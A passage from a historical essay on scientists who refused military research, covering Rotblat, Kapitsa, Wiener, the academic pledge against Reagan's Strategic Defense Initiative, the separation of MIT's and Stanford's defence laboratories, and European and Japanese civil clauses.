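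The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that agents had made up much of it, but the officer still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

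Rotblat therefore had no chance to influence the colleagues he left behind. Some had told him that they stayed out of curiosity, or because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped when the German danger ended, but feared for their careers. One or two of this second group might have followed him if he had been free to talk, but probably not many, since he thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it.

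*The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to visit Joliot, by then a known Communist. James Chadwick, the head of the British delegation, could ease the alarm by removing everyone who wasn't British, including Rotblat, who had kept his Polish nationality. Brown adds that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme. In a 1998 interview, Rotblat said that soon after arriving he had seen that his fear of a German bomb was groundless, but he had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

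Both accounts could be true, since Rotblat may have wanted to leave while his boss also wanted him gone. Leaving spared him further responsibility for the bomb, though he had already worked on it. It had no effect on the bomb's development, and the Army tested the weapon seven months later. Rotblat had more influence over his later research, because he moved into medical physics in order to "decide myself how my work should be applied". His departure became a public signal only when he wrote about it forty years later.

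### Kapitsa and the Soviet bomb

Pyotr Kapitsa was for a long time the best-known example of a Soviet scientist who refused to build nuclear weapons. He had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years until 1934, when the Soviet government stopped him from returning after a visit home. During the war he ran the Soviet oxygen industry. In August 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the atomic bomb, under Lavrenti Beria, the former head of the secret police. By December he was no longer a member. After Stalin's death, the JTA news report *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated the usual explanation, that he had refused to work on nuclear weapons.

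Kapitsa's letters to Stalin, published in Moscow in 1989, don't support this. On 3 October 1945 he complained that Beria did not respect scientists, and asked to leave the project. He asked again on 25 November, in a much longer letter about how badly the project was organised. He wrote that Beria held the conductor's baton but did not understand the score. Kapitsa wanted a cheaper and quicker route to the bomb than the American one, and a rule that administrators' orders needed a scientist's signature.

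Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, reads the threats to resign as a bid for more power. Kapitsa had complained in the second letter that he felt responsible for the whole project but had no power to do things his way. The historian David Holloway, reviewing the letters in The New York Review of Books in 1990, is kinder to Kapitsa but agrees that he did not oppose a Soviet bomb. According to Holloway, Beria spread the rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on it. Kapitsa's admirers in the West later took much the same story as proof of his principles.

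Kapitsa suffered for his refusal, whatever his motives. Beria asked for permission to arrest him, which would probably have led to his death. Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A commission then condemned Kapitsa's method of making oxygen, and in August 1946 he lost control of both the oxygen industry and his institute. He continued small experiments at his country house, and later lost a teaching post after missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. He did not become director of his institute again until 1955.

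It is hard to say how much of this was punishment for leaving the bomb project. Pavel Rubinin, Kapitsa's former assistant, thinks Beria moved against Kapitsa because Stalin had written to Kapitsa in April 1946 suggesting a meeting. Kozhevnikov adds that Kapitsa could not have defeated Beria alone, but that Beria's rivals in the leadership could have used a critic like him. Kapitsa's case is therefore poor evidence of what happened to Soviet scientists who refused on principle. His absence also did little harm to the project. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb copied from the American design, although he had argued against copying it. By then Kapitsa was studying how to use beams of energy against aircraft and missiles, and trying to interest politicians in the military value of his work.

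### Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener made his refusal public from the start. A scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, published in the Atlantic Monthly in 1947, arguing that after Hiroshima "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He also promised not to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

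Wiener knew that his refusal would not keep the paper from the engineer, who could ask for it at the government organisation that owned it, so he described his protest as "pro forma". He was glad that the paper was out of print, because the request gave him a chance to raise the moral question. He sent his letter to other scientists so that they could decide in advance what they would do.

Wiener's wartime work had been on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to aim where the plane will be when the shell arrives. Wiener treated the flight path as a series of measurements, each related to the ones before it, and worked out how to weight past positions to minimize the average squared error of the prediction. The same mathematics can separate a signal from noise. The device he built with the engineer Julian Bigelow was never used in combat, according to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing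 Wiener*, but his 1942 monograph on the theory changed how engineers thought about control.

By the time Wiener wrote the letter, he could not take any of this work back. The military's Air Materiel Command reproduced another of his reports, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), for its own use. In 1949 a publisher issued the monograph as a book, so missile engineers could buy it. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had worked out much of the theory independently. MIT News lists radio, computer vision and vehicle navigation among the theory's present uses. Wiener could still decide what to do with his future ideas. His letter became a model for later refusals, but there is no sign that it delayed the development of any missile.

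### The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative

Rotblat, Kapitsa and Wiener each acted alone. The largest test of collective refusal came in the 1980s. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to destroy them in flight. A scientist who was there that evening told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that most of his colleagues were stunned, but Edward Teller "was just beaming". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", included research on lasers, particle beams and rockets, some of them based in space.

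In the spring of 1985 its science office began to recruit university researchers. About 3,000 inquired, and officials described the response in a briefing document as "immediate and overwhelming". Critics could see that Congress might take the number as a sign of support, though an inquiry is not an endorsement or even an application. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions and later combined them into one national pledge.

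In the text reprinted by the American Physical Society, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a programme "of dubious scientific validity" just when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", encouraged others to join them, and hoped to persuade the public and Congress not to support the programme. Eight computer scientists at Berkeley, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, had signed a very similar refusal in late 1985, according to *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

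By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* names Steven Weinberg and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar among them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* reported that the total had reached nearly 7,000 by October, including nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments. John Kogut, an Illinois physicist who helped organise the pledge, said in the article that slowing the programme's growth would give Congress time to reconsider, and that Congress would then scrap it.

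Scientists at industrial and government laboratories wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to the scale of exploratory research. By October, more than 2,000 current and former staff had signed it. They did not promise to refuse SDI money, because laboratory staff usually have little say over their funding sources, and for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Labs, said the signers also wanted to correct the impression that critics were outside the scientific mainstream.

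### The polls and the other side

People who sign a petition may not be typical of their profession. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, therefore paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. The physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, but their answers depended a great deal on which part of the programme they were asked about.

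| Stage of SDI | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

The physicists also agreed, by 83 to 11 per cent, that the Soviets could find ways around a system that worked against current weapons. Those who said they knew most about SDI opposed it most strongly. Dislike of Reagan does not explain the result very well, because 47 per cent approved of his overall performance.

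The poll is better evidence for the organisers' opinion of SDI than for a boycott. A large majority of physicists accepted laboratory research, but the pledge ruled out taking SDI money even for that. The organisers could reply that the sponsor was using research contracts to gain respectability, so even a harmless contract would help the programme.

Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) formed the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, with Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University as acting chairman. About 90 scientists joined at first, roughly half of them physicists, including John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. They told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose a promising idea so early, and that thousands of others agreed with them. They never produced nearly that many names, though scientists with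 SDI contracts had less reason to sign anything.

Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, replied that few engineers had signed the pledge and that very little of the programme's work was basic research. If he was right, SDI would still have had most of the people it needed even if everyone in the most prestigious physics departments had refused. Many signers had probably never worked on anything SDI wanted, so they gave up little by signing.

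Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s, objected to the boycott for another reason. He was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he argued that professors should not press colleagues to refuse a sponsor. Academics are used to judging one another's work, and he thought it harmful for them to judge whether a colleague's cause is just as well. The pledge was voluntary, so "violates" seems too strong. Still, a young physicist who needed senior colleagues' votes for tenure might not have felt free to apply for SDI money if most of them had signed.

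Officials put pressure on scientists too. Donald Hicks, an under-secretary of defence, had told senators that he did not want to fund outspoken critics of the department's aims, "even for basic research". Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* describes a meeting in April 1986 where Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist and George's daughter, criticised officials for treating participation in SDI research as support for the programme. At the same meeting, Charles Schwartz of Berkeley proposed that physicists worldwide gradually stop any work that contributed to the arms race. The audience was friendly but unpersuaded, and the students were more interested in his concern that graduates could not find civilian jobs.

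Mathematicians expressed their opposition through their professional society. In 1988 about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on five resolutions, nearly twice the usual turnout in elections for its officers. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that 57 per cent supported the first, which said that the society would not support SDI and its representatives would not seek SDI money. Members also agreed, by two to one, that military funding might skew and ultimately harm mathematics, and urged more effort to find other money. The votes did not stop any individual mathematician from taking a contract.

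### Parnas and the software

David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on designing large programs, had consulted for the Navy for years, so he could not easily be dismissed as an opponent of the military. In 1985 he joined an SDI panel on computing, then resigned in June after its first meeting and sent the sponsor a set of short essays explaining why. He published them that autumn.

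Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. Its designers would not know what weapons and decoys the Soviets would use. They could not test it realistically without a nuclear war. Programmers normally fix a large system's faults after people start using it, but a missile attack would be over in minutes, so this system would have to work the first time.

The other panel members stayed, and in December they concluded that the software was feasible if the system was divided into parts that could fight without much central coordination. Parnas's resignation had still started a serious technical argument, and unlike Rotblat, he could explain his reasons in public. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment shared some of his doubts, warning of a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

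### The physicists' report of 1987

The American Physical Society had decided in November 1983 to study lasers and particle beams, which it called directed-energy weapons. The Pentagon encouraged the study, apparently hoping it would unite scientists behind the president's aims, and gave the panel access to classified information. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led the panel. Some other members came from the Air Force and the weapons laboratories. Another was Edwin Salpeter, who had resigned from JASON in 1970.

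Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* describes how hard it was to publish the panel's report. The panel submitted it in September 1986, believing it was unclassified. In December SDI officials told the panel they considered about half of it secret, and members spent the next few weeks replacing material with their own calculations or published references. Lawyers and security officials in several departments and the armed services then read the new version. In March 1987 Patel received a version with cuts that the panel refused to accept. After negotiations, officials restored some of the cuts, and the society released the report on 23 April.

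In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel and their colleagues estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and some needed far more. An excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet light, had reached about 10,000 joules in a pulse, but destroying missiles from the ground would take at least 100 million. The panel thought it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to decide whether such weapons could work. It did not study software or cost in detail, and it did not review rockets.

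Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos challenged the report on ten technical points, and *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (1987) includes replies by Bloembergen and Patel. Canavan and Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, also argued that the panel overrated some Soviet countermeasures. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* explains, for example, that spinning a missile would spread a laser beam's heat, but its builders would have to strengthen it and reduce its payload. This may be right, but it would not close a 10,000-fold gap.

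### What changed the programme's course

Congress started to limit SDI's growth before the physicists published their report. It cut the request for 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and was expected to cut the next year's from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less, according to The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. The article attributes the cuts partly to the programme's declining technical credibility and partly to anger over the administration's new interpretation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Congress also faced a large deficit. In 1985 the Senate had refused, by 57 votes to 38, to cut more than $1 billion from a budget of about $3 billion, so spending still rose. This was roughly the slower growth that Kogut had wanted, but Congress did not go on to scrap SDI.

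SDI also narrowed. Its managers said budget cuts had forced them to limit several technologies, while aides to three Democratic senators, who had interviewed more than 75 people involved in the work, blamed technical failures. Both groups had an interest in the explanation they gave. By the spring of 1987 officials were already planning to deploy simpler systems early, and the emphasis was moving from lasers to space-based rockets. The physicists' report made it much harder to claim that lasers would soon be ready, but it did not cause this shift, which had already begun.

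The report probably did more than the pledge to change what people believed about the technology, because its authors had seen classified information and the sponsor had cleared the text. Parnas did something similar for software. The pledge made it difficult for officials to keep claiming that scientists were enthusiastic, though it did not leave SDI short of researchers. Legislators who already had doubts could cite the pledge, but how many votes it changed, if any, is unknown.

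The end of the Cold War had a larger effect. In 1991, as the Soviet threat faded, President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards stopping small attacks. Two years later the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and concentrated on ground-based defences. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield that would again include interceptors in space.

### The quantum scientists' manifesto

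In the summer of 2025, researchers at a workshop in Benasque, Spain, discussed the growing military interest in quantum technology, such as very precise clocks and sensors that could help forces navigate without satellites. On 13 January 2026 they published a manifesto under the name Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026). They do not want armed forces to use their results, or anyone to use them to watch or control populations, and they object to military money for research. They also want a public database of every public-university project that military or defence agencies fund.

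Unlike the SDI pledge, the manifesto does not commit its signers to refuse military funding. The organisers invite colleagues who have such funding to join the debate, since many researchers have few other sources. This makes the manifesto easier to sign, but signing it does not in itself deprive the military of any research. Some people still preferred to sign anonymously. The International Peace Bureau's *Quantum Scientists Publish Manifesto Against the Militarization of Research* takes this as a sign that open opposition is professionally risky.

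About fifty people signed the manifesto at first, and more than 250 had signed by mid-February. Marco Cattaneo of the University of Helsinki, one of the organisers, said the group was "not naïve" and did not expect to stop military uses completely (Banks 2026, *Quantum scientists release 'manifesto' opposing the militarization of quantum research*). The group hopes at least to keep military uses and classified quantum research out of public universities. So far the manifesto's known effects are the signatures, some press coverage and a mailing list for further campaigns. The database is still only a proposal.

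## University rules and the separation of defence laboratories

The 2026 manifesto by quantum scientists opposes military research in public universities. The power to close a laboratory lies with the university, which employs the staff and signs the contracts, rather than with a group of professors. In 1969, as protests against the Vietnam War spread, students and faculty at MIT and Stanford tried to make their universities use that power.

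A university that has doubts about a defence laboratory can ban classified work there, which is a clear rule but does not cover unclassified military research. It can keep the laboratory and redirect it to civilian problems, if someone will fund that work. Or it can make the laboratory independent, which ends the university's part in the work and also its influence over what the laboratory does next.

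### MIT's two special laboratories

Lincoln Laboratory, near an Air Force base in Lexington, Massachusetts, worked on radar, satellite communications and ways to tell an incoming warhead from a decoy. By the late 1960s the Defense Department supplied 98 per cent of its funding, according to Bridger. The Instrumentation Laboratory, close to the main campus, employed about 1,900 people and got more than half its budget from the department. Charles Stark Draper, the engineer who had founded it in the 1930s, still ran it.

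Draper specialised in inertial guidance. As Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag explain in *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own history, gyroscopes measure changes in a vehicle's direction and accelerometers measure changes in its velocity. A computer adds up these changes from a known starting point, so the vehicle can find its way without an outside signal that an enemy could jam. Draper's engineers used this method to guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. They also used it for the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile and its successor, Poseidon, which could send several warheads to separate targets.

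### The stoppage of 4 March 1969

The protest at MIT began with a dinner conversation among a few young physicists, who proposed that scientists stop research for a day to discuss the misuse of science. Well-known professors, including Victor Weisskopf and the linguist Noam Chomsky, soon supported them. The students and professors then quarrelled over tactics. The students formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee, which wanted MIT to give up Defense Department money and convert the special laboratories to other work. The professors formed the Union of Concerned Scientists, which later opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative.

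MIT's leaders were wary at first. The *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969) record that several professors listed as sponsors had not approved the statement announcing the event and would object to its call for a work stoppage. After negotiation, the organisers took MIT's name off their letterhead. The administration later cancelled classes so that people could attend the discussions, which also made the day look less like a strike.

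Some professors liked the meetings but not the stoppage. In *Public Statement*, Abkowitz, Bloomfield and colleagues (1969) objected that a stoppage prejudged the questions under discussion and implied that MIT's research was antisocial. They argued that nearly all of it was pure research or directed at useful ends such as pollution control and medical technology, and that research was not something to turn on and off "like a faucet". One of the 18 signers was Jerrold Zacharias, at whose summer house Robert McNamara had approved the Vietnam barrier. The statement's description of MIT's research may have been fair for the campus, but it is hard to apply to Lincoln or the Instrumentation Laboratory.

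On the day, audiences often filled a 1,200-seat hall, while most laboratories worked normally. William McMillan, a chemist who had just spent two years advising General Westmoreland in Vietnam, told the audience that universities were doing too little for the war effort. He listed projects, such as mine detection, that he thought could shorten the war and save lives. Chomsky wanted universities to stop accepting defence contracts altogether.

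The most practical speaker was probably Ronald Probstein, who had helped redirect MIT's small Fluid Mechanics Laboratory. In 1966 the laboratory held $300,000 in defence contracts for work related to missile re-entry and space exploration. Its staff worried that this was unbalanced and looked for civilian problems that needed the same mathematics and chemistry, such as chimney smoke, desalination and the spread of bladder infections. By 1969 the laboratory had twice as much outside money, and only 35 per cent of it came from defence.

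That is about $210,000, so the laboratory had given up less than a third of its defence money and added far more from civilian sponsors. The change was real, but it depended on growth, and many of the laboratory's civilian proposals had failed to win funding.

### What the review panel heard

The 4 March protest achieved little as a strike, but the students kept pressing MIT, which agreed in late April to review its special laboratories. William Pounds, the dean of its management school, led a panel of 22 that included Weisskopf, Chomsky, students and staff from both laboratories.

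The panel asked what would happen to Poseidon if MIT stopped working on it. Managers at the Instrumentation Laboratory replied that research on the multiple warheads would continue at companies such as Raytheon and General Electric but would cost more. George Kistiakowsky, who had resigned from the barrier project the year before, thought that closing the laboratory would leave Poseidon with somewhat worse guidance but would not halt the arms race.

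Roger Woodbury, the laboratory's deputy director, also told the panel that without its inventions industry might have needed another twenty years to reach the same point in inertial guidance. He wanted to show how valuable the laboratory was, so he may have exaggerated. Still, both claims could be true if Draper's group was very hard to replace while it was inventing the technology and much easier to replace after companies had learned to build it. In that case, MIT had more power to delay missile guidance in the early 1950s, when hardly anyone on campus objected, than in 1969.

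Lincoln's staff defended the laboratory on different grounds, saying that one with MIT's independence could tell the government when a weapon would not work. Joel Resnick, who analysed missile defences there, described briefings after which nobody doubted that the planned Sentinel system would be ineffective. Chomsky did not question the staff's honesty but thought that a laboratory with one sponsor, whose employees all needed security clearances, would have a narrow range of opinion.

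Paul Easton, a physicist who had left Lincoln in 1968, gave the panel a less flattering account. He said that most of his group had not believed a missile defence would work and had laughed at the politicians who supported it, but had kept working on it out of team spirit. One former employee's account is weak evidence about a whole laboratory, but it suggests that experts' private doubts need not slow a project.

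Lincoln had also done some work for the Vietnam War. Its director, Milton Clauser, acknowledged under questioning that the laboratory had designed a mobile radar to detect moving people, and that the military had sent one to protect an American camp. Other researchers there were developing a way to find underground tunnels.

Many people at MIT did not want to lose the laboratories. MIT's comptroller warned that separation could add $12 million to the university's overhead costs. A union representing 860 employees threatened to go to court if MIT cut their research, and most of the letters to the panel defended the laboratories.

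Chomsky also wanted MIT to keep the laboratories, but for the opposite reason. He argued that MIT should forbid them to work on counter-insurgency, offensive military action or the development of weapons systems, which it could no longer do if it let them go. He accepted that the Defense Department might take over Lincoln Laboratory if the restrictions were too tight.

In its first report, on 31 May, the panel recommended keeping both laboratories and shifting them towards civilian work. It wanted MIT to stop work on Poseidon immediately, because it thought a university should not produce prototypes and systems ready to deploy. It also thought Lincoln should have handed the people-detecting radar to the military when testing began. It proposed a standing committee to advise MIT's president on future contracts. The panel declined to judge military policy, and Chomsky replied in a separate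 statement that accepting defence contracts was already a political judgement.

### The attempt to redirect Draper's laboratory

That October, more than 95 per cent of the faculty who voted chose to keep the laboratories provisionally, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense*. The laboratories could continue much of their defence work but had to look for civilian money. Howard Johnson, MIT's president, announced that the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed. He also warned that MIT might have to separate completely from the laboratories if it could not find enough money to change them.

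Giving up the Poseidon contract had a limited effect because MIT withdrew after much of the inventive work was done. The Navy had already flown the missile in 1968 with guidance that the laboratory had designed.

MIT's governing board then decided to accept no new contracts for weapons or weapons development. Draper disagreed and retired as the laboratory's director. In The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, he said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" He predicted that a lack of civilian funding would drive some researchers away. Charles Miller, a civil engineer who used computers to study cities, was to replace him on 1 January 1970.

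The new rule left room for military research, because the board added that MIT might still advance technology "in areas that have defense applications". Almost any improvement in a gyroscope would fit that description. A researcher could therefore stop designing a particular missile but still develop parts that would make later missiles more accurate.

Money was a bigger problem. The Pentagon gave the laboratory about $27 million a year, half its budget, while Probstein's laboratory, the model for conversion, had roughly $600,000 in total. It was much easier to find new sponsors for a few professors who studied fluids than for nearly two thousand people with experience in guidance. The larger laboratory's main civilian customer, the Apollo programme, had also already reached the Moon.

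Johnson eventually decided to separate the Instrumentation Laboratory from MIT and keep Lincoln. According to AIP's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Standing Committee on Special Laboratories records*, the panel's final report contributed to his decision, even though the panel had wanted MIT to keep both. In May 1970 the faculty voted for a standing committee to report on the multiple-warhead work and other classified research. On 1 July 1973 the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then named after Draper, became an independent non-profit corporation.

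### After the separation

The new corporation continued to design missile guidance. By its twenty-fifth anniversary, the laboratory had designed five generations of guidance for the Navy's submarine missiles, according to Morgan and colleagues. They describe a relationship with the Navy that had continued for more than forty years, from Polaris to Trident, and do not treat the separation from MIT as a break in it.

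Nuclear weapons were still Draper Laboratory's main business in 1980. Wiltshire, in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, quotes the 1979 annual report, in which the laboratory called guidance for Air Force and Navy strategic systems its "principal endeavor". The projects included Trident I and cruise missiles. A company official said the laboratory was open to other markets. Protesters stood outside every Monday to ask for civilian work.

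MIT had also kept its ties to the laboratory. A third of the laboratory's board had MIT affiliations, and more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. MIT's catalogue described the laboratory's work to students as the guidance of "aerospace and marine vehicles", a euphemism that covered the Trident missile.

Separation did not stop the defence research and hardly moved it. MIT did lose the right to refuse a contract, which it had used at least occasionally before 1969. Jack Ruina, the vice president in charge of the special laboratories, told the panel that they had turned down intelligence work and research on chemical and biological weapons. An independent board could make the same choices, but MIT's students and professors no longer had a vote or a committee through which to demand them.

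Separation meant that MIT no longer managed a laboratory that produced missile designs, and people who thought a university should not do that had good reason to be pleased. But it had little effect on control in the narrow sense used here, because the laboratory continued to do the same kind of work for the same customer.

MIT probably kept Lincoln because it mostly studied and tested technology, whereas the Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance for missiles that the Navy was about to deploy, and the panel had objected most strongly to deployment-ready weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists also thought it was more urgent to stop the Instrumentation Laboratory's work and that Lincoln could change gradually. Lincoln was also off campus, so fewer students walked past it. Its sponsor probably had little to do with the decision, since Lincoln depended on defence money even more than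 the Instrumentation Laboratory did.

### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford had a similar problem with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which it had founded in 1946 to do contract research for businesses. Too few businesses paid, so SRI turned to the armed forces. Leslie reports that by 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, while the university had about 1,000 faculty. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts and Stanford held $16.4 million. SRI's projects included chemical weapons research and counter-insurgency studies in Thailand.

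The university also did classified work on its own campus, mostly in electronics. After the university admitted in 1966 that the CIA was paying for some of it, a faculty subcommittee spent a year investigating and found little evidence that secrecy had harmed academic values. The subcommittee also defended letting students work on classified contracts, arguing that keeping them out would be paternalistic.

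By the spring of 1969 few students would accept this. On 9 April protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory and stayed for nine days. On 18 April about 8,000 people attended an outdoor meeting and voted to commend the protesters for drawing attention to the research. Six days later the academic senate passed rules that effectively banned classified research from campus.

The ban affected about $2 million in contracts. That autumn the Systems Techniques Laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff took $800,000 in contracts to SRI, a couple of miles away in Menlo Park. Six others started their own businesses. If the two contract figures cover the same period, about two fifths of the banned work, by value, moved to SRI. Some of the rest may have ended or moved elsewhere with other researchers. Bridger thinks the changes at leading universities helped defence research grow at less prestigious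 ones and at private companies in the suburbs.

Stanford's ban on classified research changed the university more than the military. Graduate students no longer learned engineering on projects they could not discuss openly, which matters at a teaching institution. The ban still allowed unclassified defence contracts, including those that students and faculty later traced to military objectives.

A committee of faculty and students considered SRI's future. Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself under legal restrictions on chemical weapons, counter-insurgency and other "morally offensive" research, which might have given Stanford some lasting control. Some thought such rules would be too vague and preferred to get the best price and spend the money well. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take charge of SRI and convert it, arguing that a sale would leave the research unchanged. Chomsky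 was making a similar argument at MIT.

SRI's staff disliked all the proposed restrictions. On 13 May the trustees voted to sell SRI without restrictions, expressing only a hope that it would do more for society. They feared that restrictions would cripple a first-rate institute, and they did not want the university to run a large contract research business. Students blocked the entrance to an SRI building until police drove them back with clubs and tear gas.

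In January 1970 Stanford's trustees announced that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) would pay for its separation from the university with 1 per cent of its gross revenue each year, until the total reached $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, that would be about $580,000 a year for 43 years. Stanford gave up any power to refuse SRI's military contracts but would still receive a small share of the income from them.

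It is hard to know whether the restrictions would have worked. Someone would have had to decide whether a study of Thai villages was counter-insurgency or ordinary social science, and SRI could have described its projects as social science to avoid the restrictions. But the trustees also gave up a ban on chemical weapons research, which would have been fairly easy to understand.

### When the defence money fell

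Cuts in Defense Department funding affected far more university research than the rules at MIT and Stanford did. From 1945 to 1970 the department was the most important funder of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. Its support fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. In a July 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gross and colleagues attribute the fall to political pressure, including the Mansfield Amendment.

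Gross and colleagues study the effects of the cuts by comparing early-career scientists who had defence funding in 1970 with their peers, and they separately examine the areas of technology most exposed to the cuts. Besides the departures from universities and the long decline in defence patents, they find that the United States had fewer university scientists, produced fewer doctorates and published less research than it would have without the cuts. Some of the affected scientists became more likely to patent, but science-based innovation appears to have fallen overall in the related technologies, and the American lead shrank in fields that the Department of Defense had driven.

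Some of the physicists who left universities may have done so anyway. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes how the postwar boom in physics funding stopped suddenly at the end of the 1960s, which would have pushed physicists out of universities regardless of who funded their work. Comparing defence-funded scientists with their peers only partly corrects for this. Both groups faced a bad job market, but a defence-funded specialist in electronics probably had better offers from industry than the average scientist did.

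The findings are still evidence that withdrawing universities from defence work affects the military. But Congress and the Pentagon controlled the money, and no single university could have had such an effect. The damage also went well beyond weapons. Senator Mansfield had wanted civilian agencies to pay for the research, but the fall in doctorates suggests that they did not replace enough of the lost money.

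### Civil clauses and pressure from sponsors

Some institutions outside the United States refused military research from the start. In Germany, many universities and laboratories have civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful, civilian purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces these clauses to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. The university's predecessor had helped to arm Nazi Germany, so the people in charge avoided calling the founding a reopening. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a similar rule in its 1954 convention, under which it may have "no concern with work for military requirements".

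A civil clause can prevent a weapons laboratory from developing inside a university, which is much easier than converting a laboratory with two thousand employees to civilian work. It cannot stop armed forces from using the university's published results. Someone also has to judge whether a project is civilian, and the arguments over Stanford's contracts show that a professor and a sponsor can describe the same work very differently.

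Many German clauses are voluntary, and governments have begun to challenge them. In January 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military aims. Two months later, the German research ministry proposed financial incentives for civilian and military institutions to work together, and a commission of experts suggested ending the separation between the two kinds of research. In June the directors of DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, opened a discussion about whether to allow military research there, and opponents soon started a petition.

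Altmann and colleagues are campaigning to keep the clauses, so they emphasise the threats to them, but their worry about money is reasonable. If European governments spend much more on defence and less on civilian science, a laboratory may drop its clause so that it can accept defence money to pay its staff. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, has also criticised the possibility that civilian research funds will go to dual-use and military projects.

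The Science Council of Japan promised in 1950, and again in 1967, to stay out of military research. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund university projects directly. In 2017 the council reaffirmed its promises, objected to the government's involvement in the research and asked for more funding for civilian research instead.

In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding, and some cut ties to comply, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). The order concerned research partners rather than weapons work. But a university that bans classified work can still be vulnerable to this kind of threat, because it also needs federal money for research unrelated to defence.

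## Public campaigns and treaties

Ending a university's defence contract doesn't take back research that the armed forces are already using. Scientists who object at that stage have to find out what effects the research is having, and then persuade someone with the power to stop its use. In the 1960s biologists tried this with the herbicides that American aircraft were spraying over Vietnam, and some of them also campaigned against biological weapons. Physicists had led most of the earlier arguments about weapons, but, as Bridger notes, the use of chemicals in Vietnam brought in botanists and ecologists.

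### Galston's soybeans and Agent Orange

In the early 1940s, most soybeans grown in Illinois flowered too late to set pods before the frost. Arthur Galston, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, found that a synthetic compound called TIBA made them flower sooner. If he used too much, the leaves fell off. Peterson (2004), in *Arthur W. Galston*, quotes him as saying he had "inadvertently developed an effective defoliating agent". Galston finished his doctorate in 1943 and thought no more about it.

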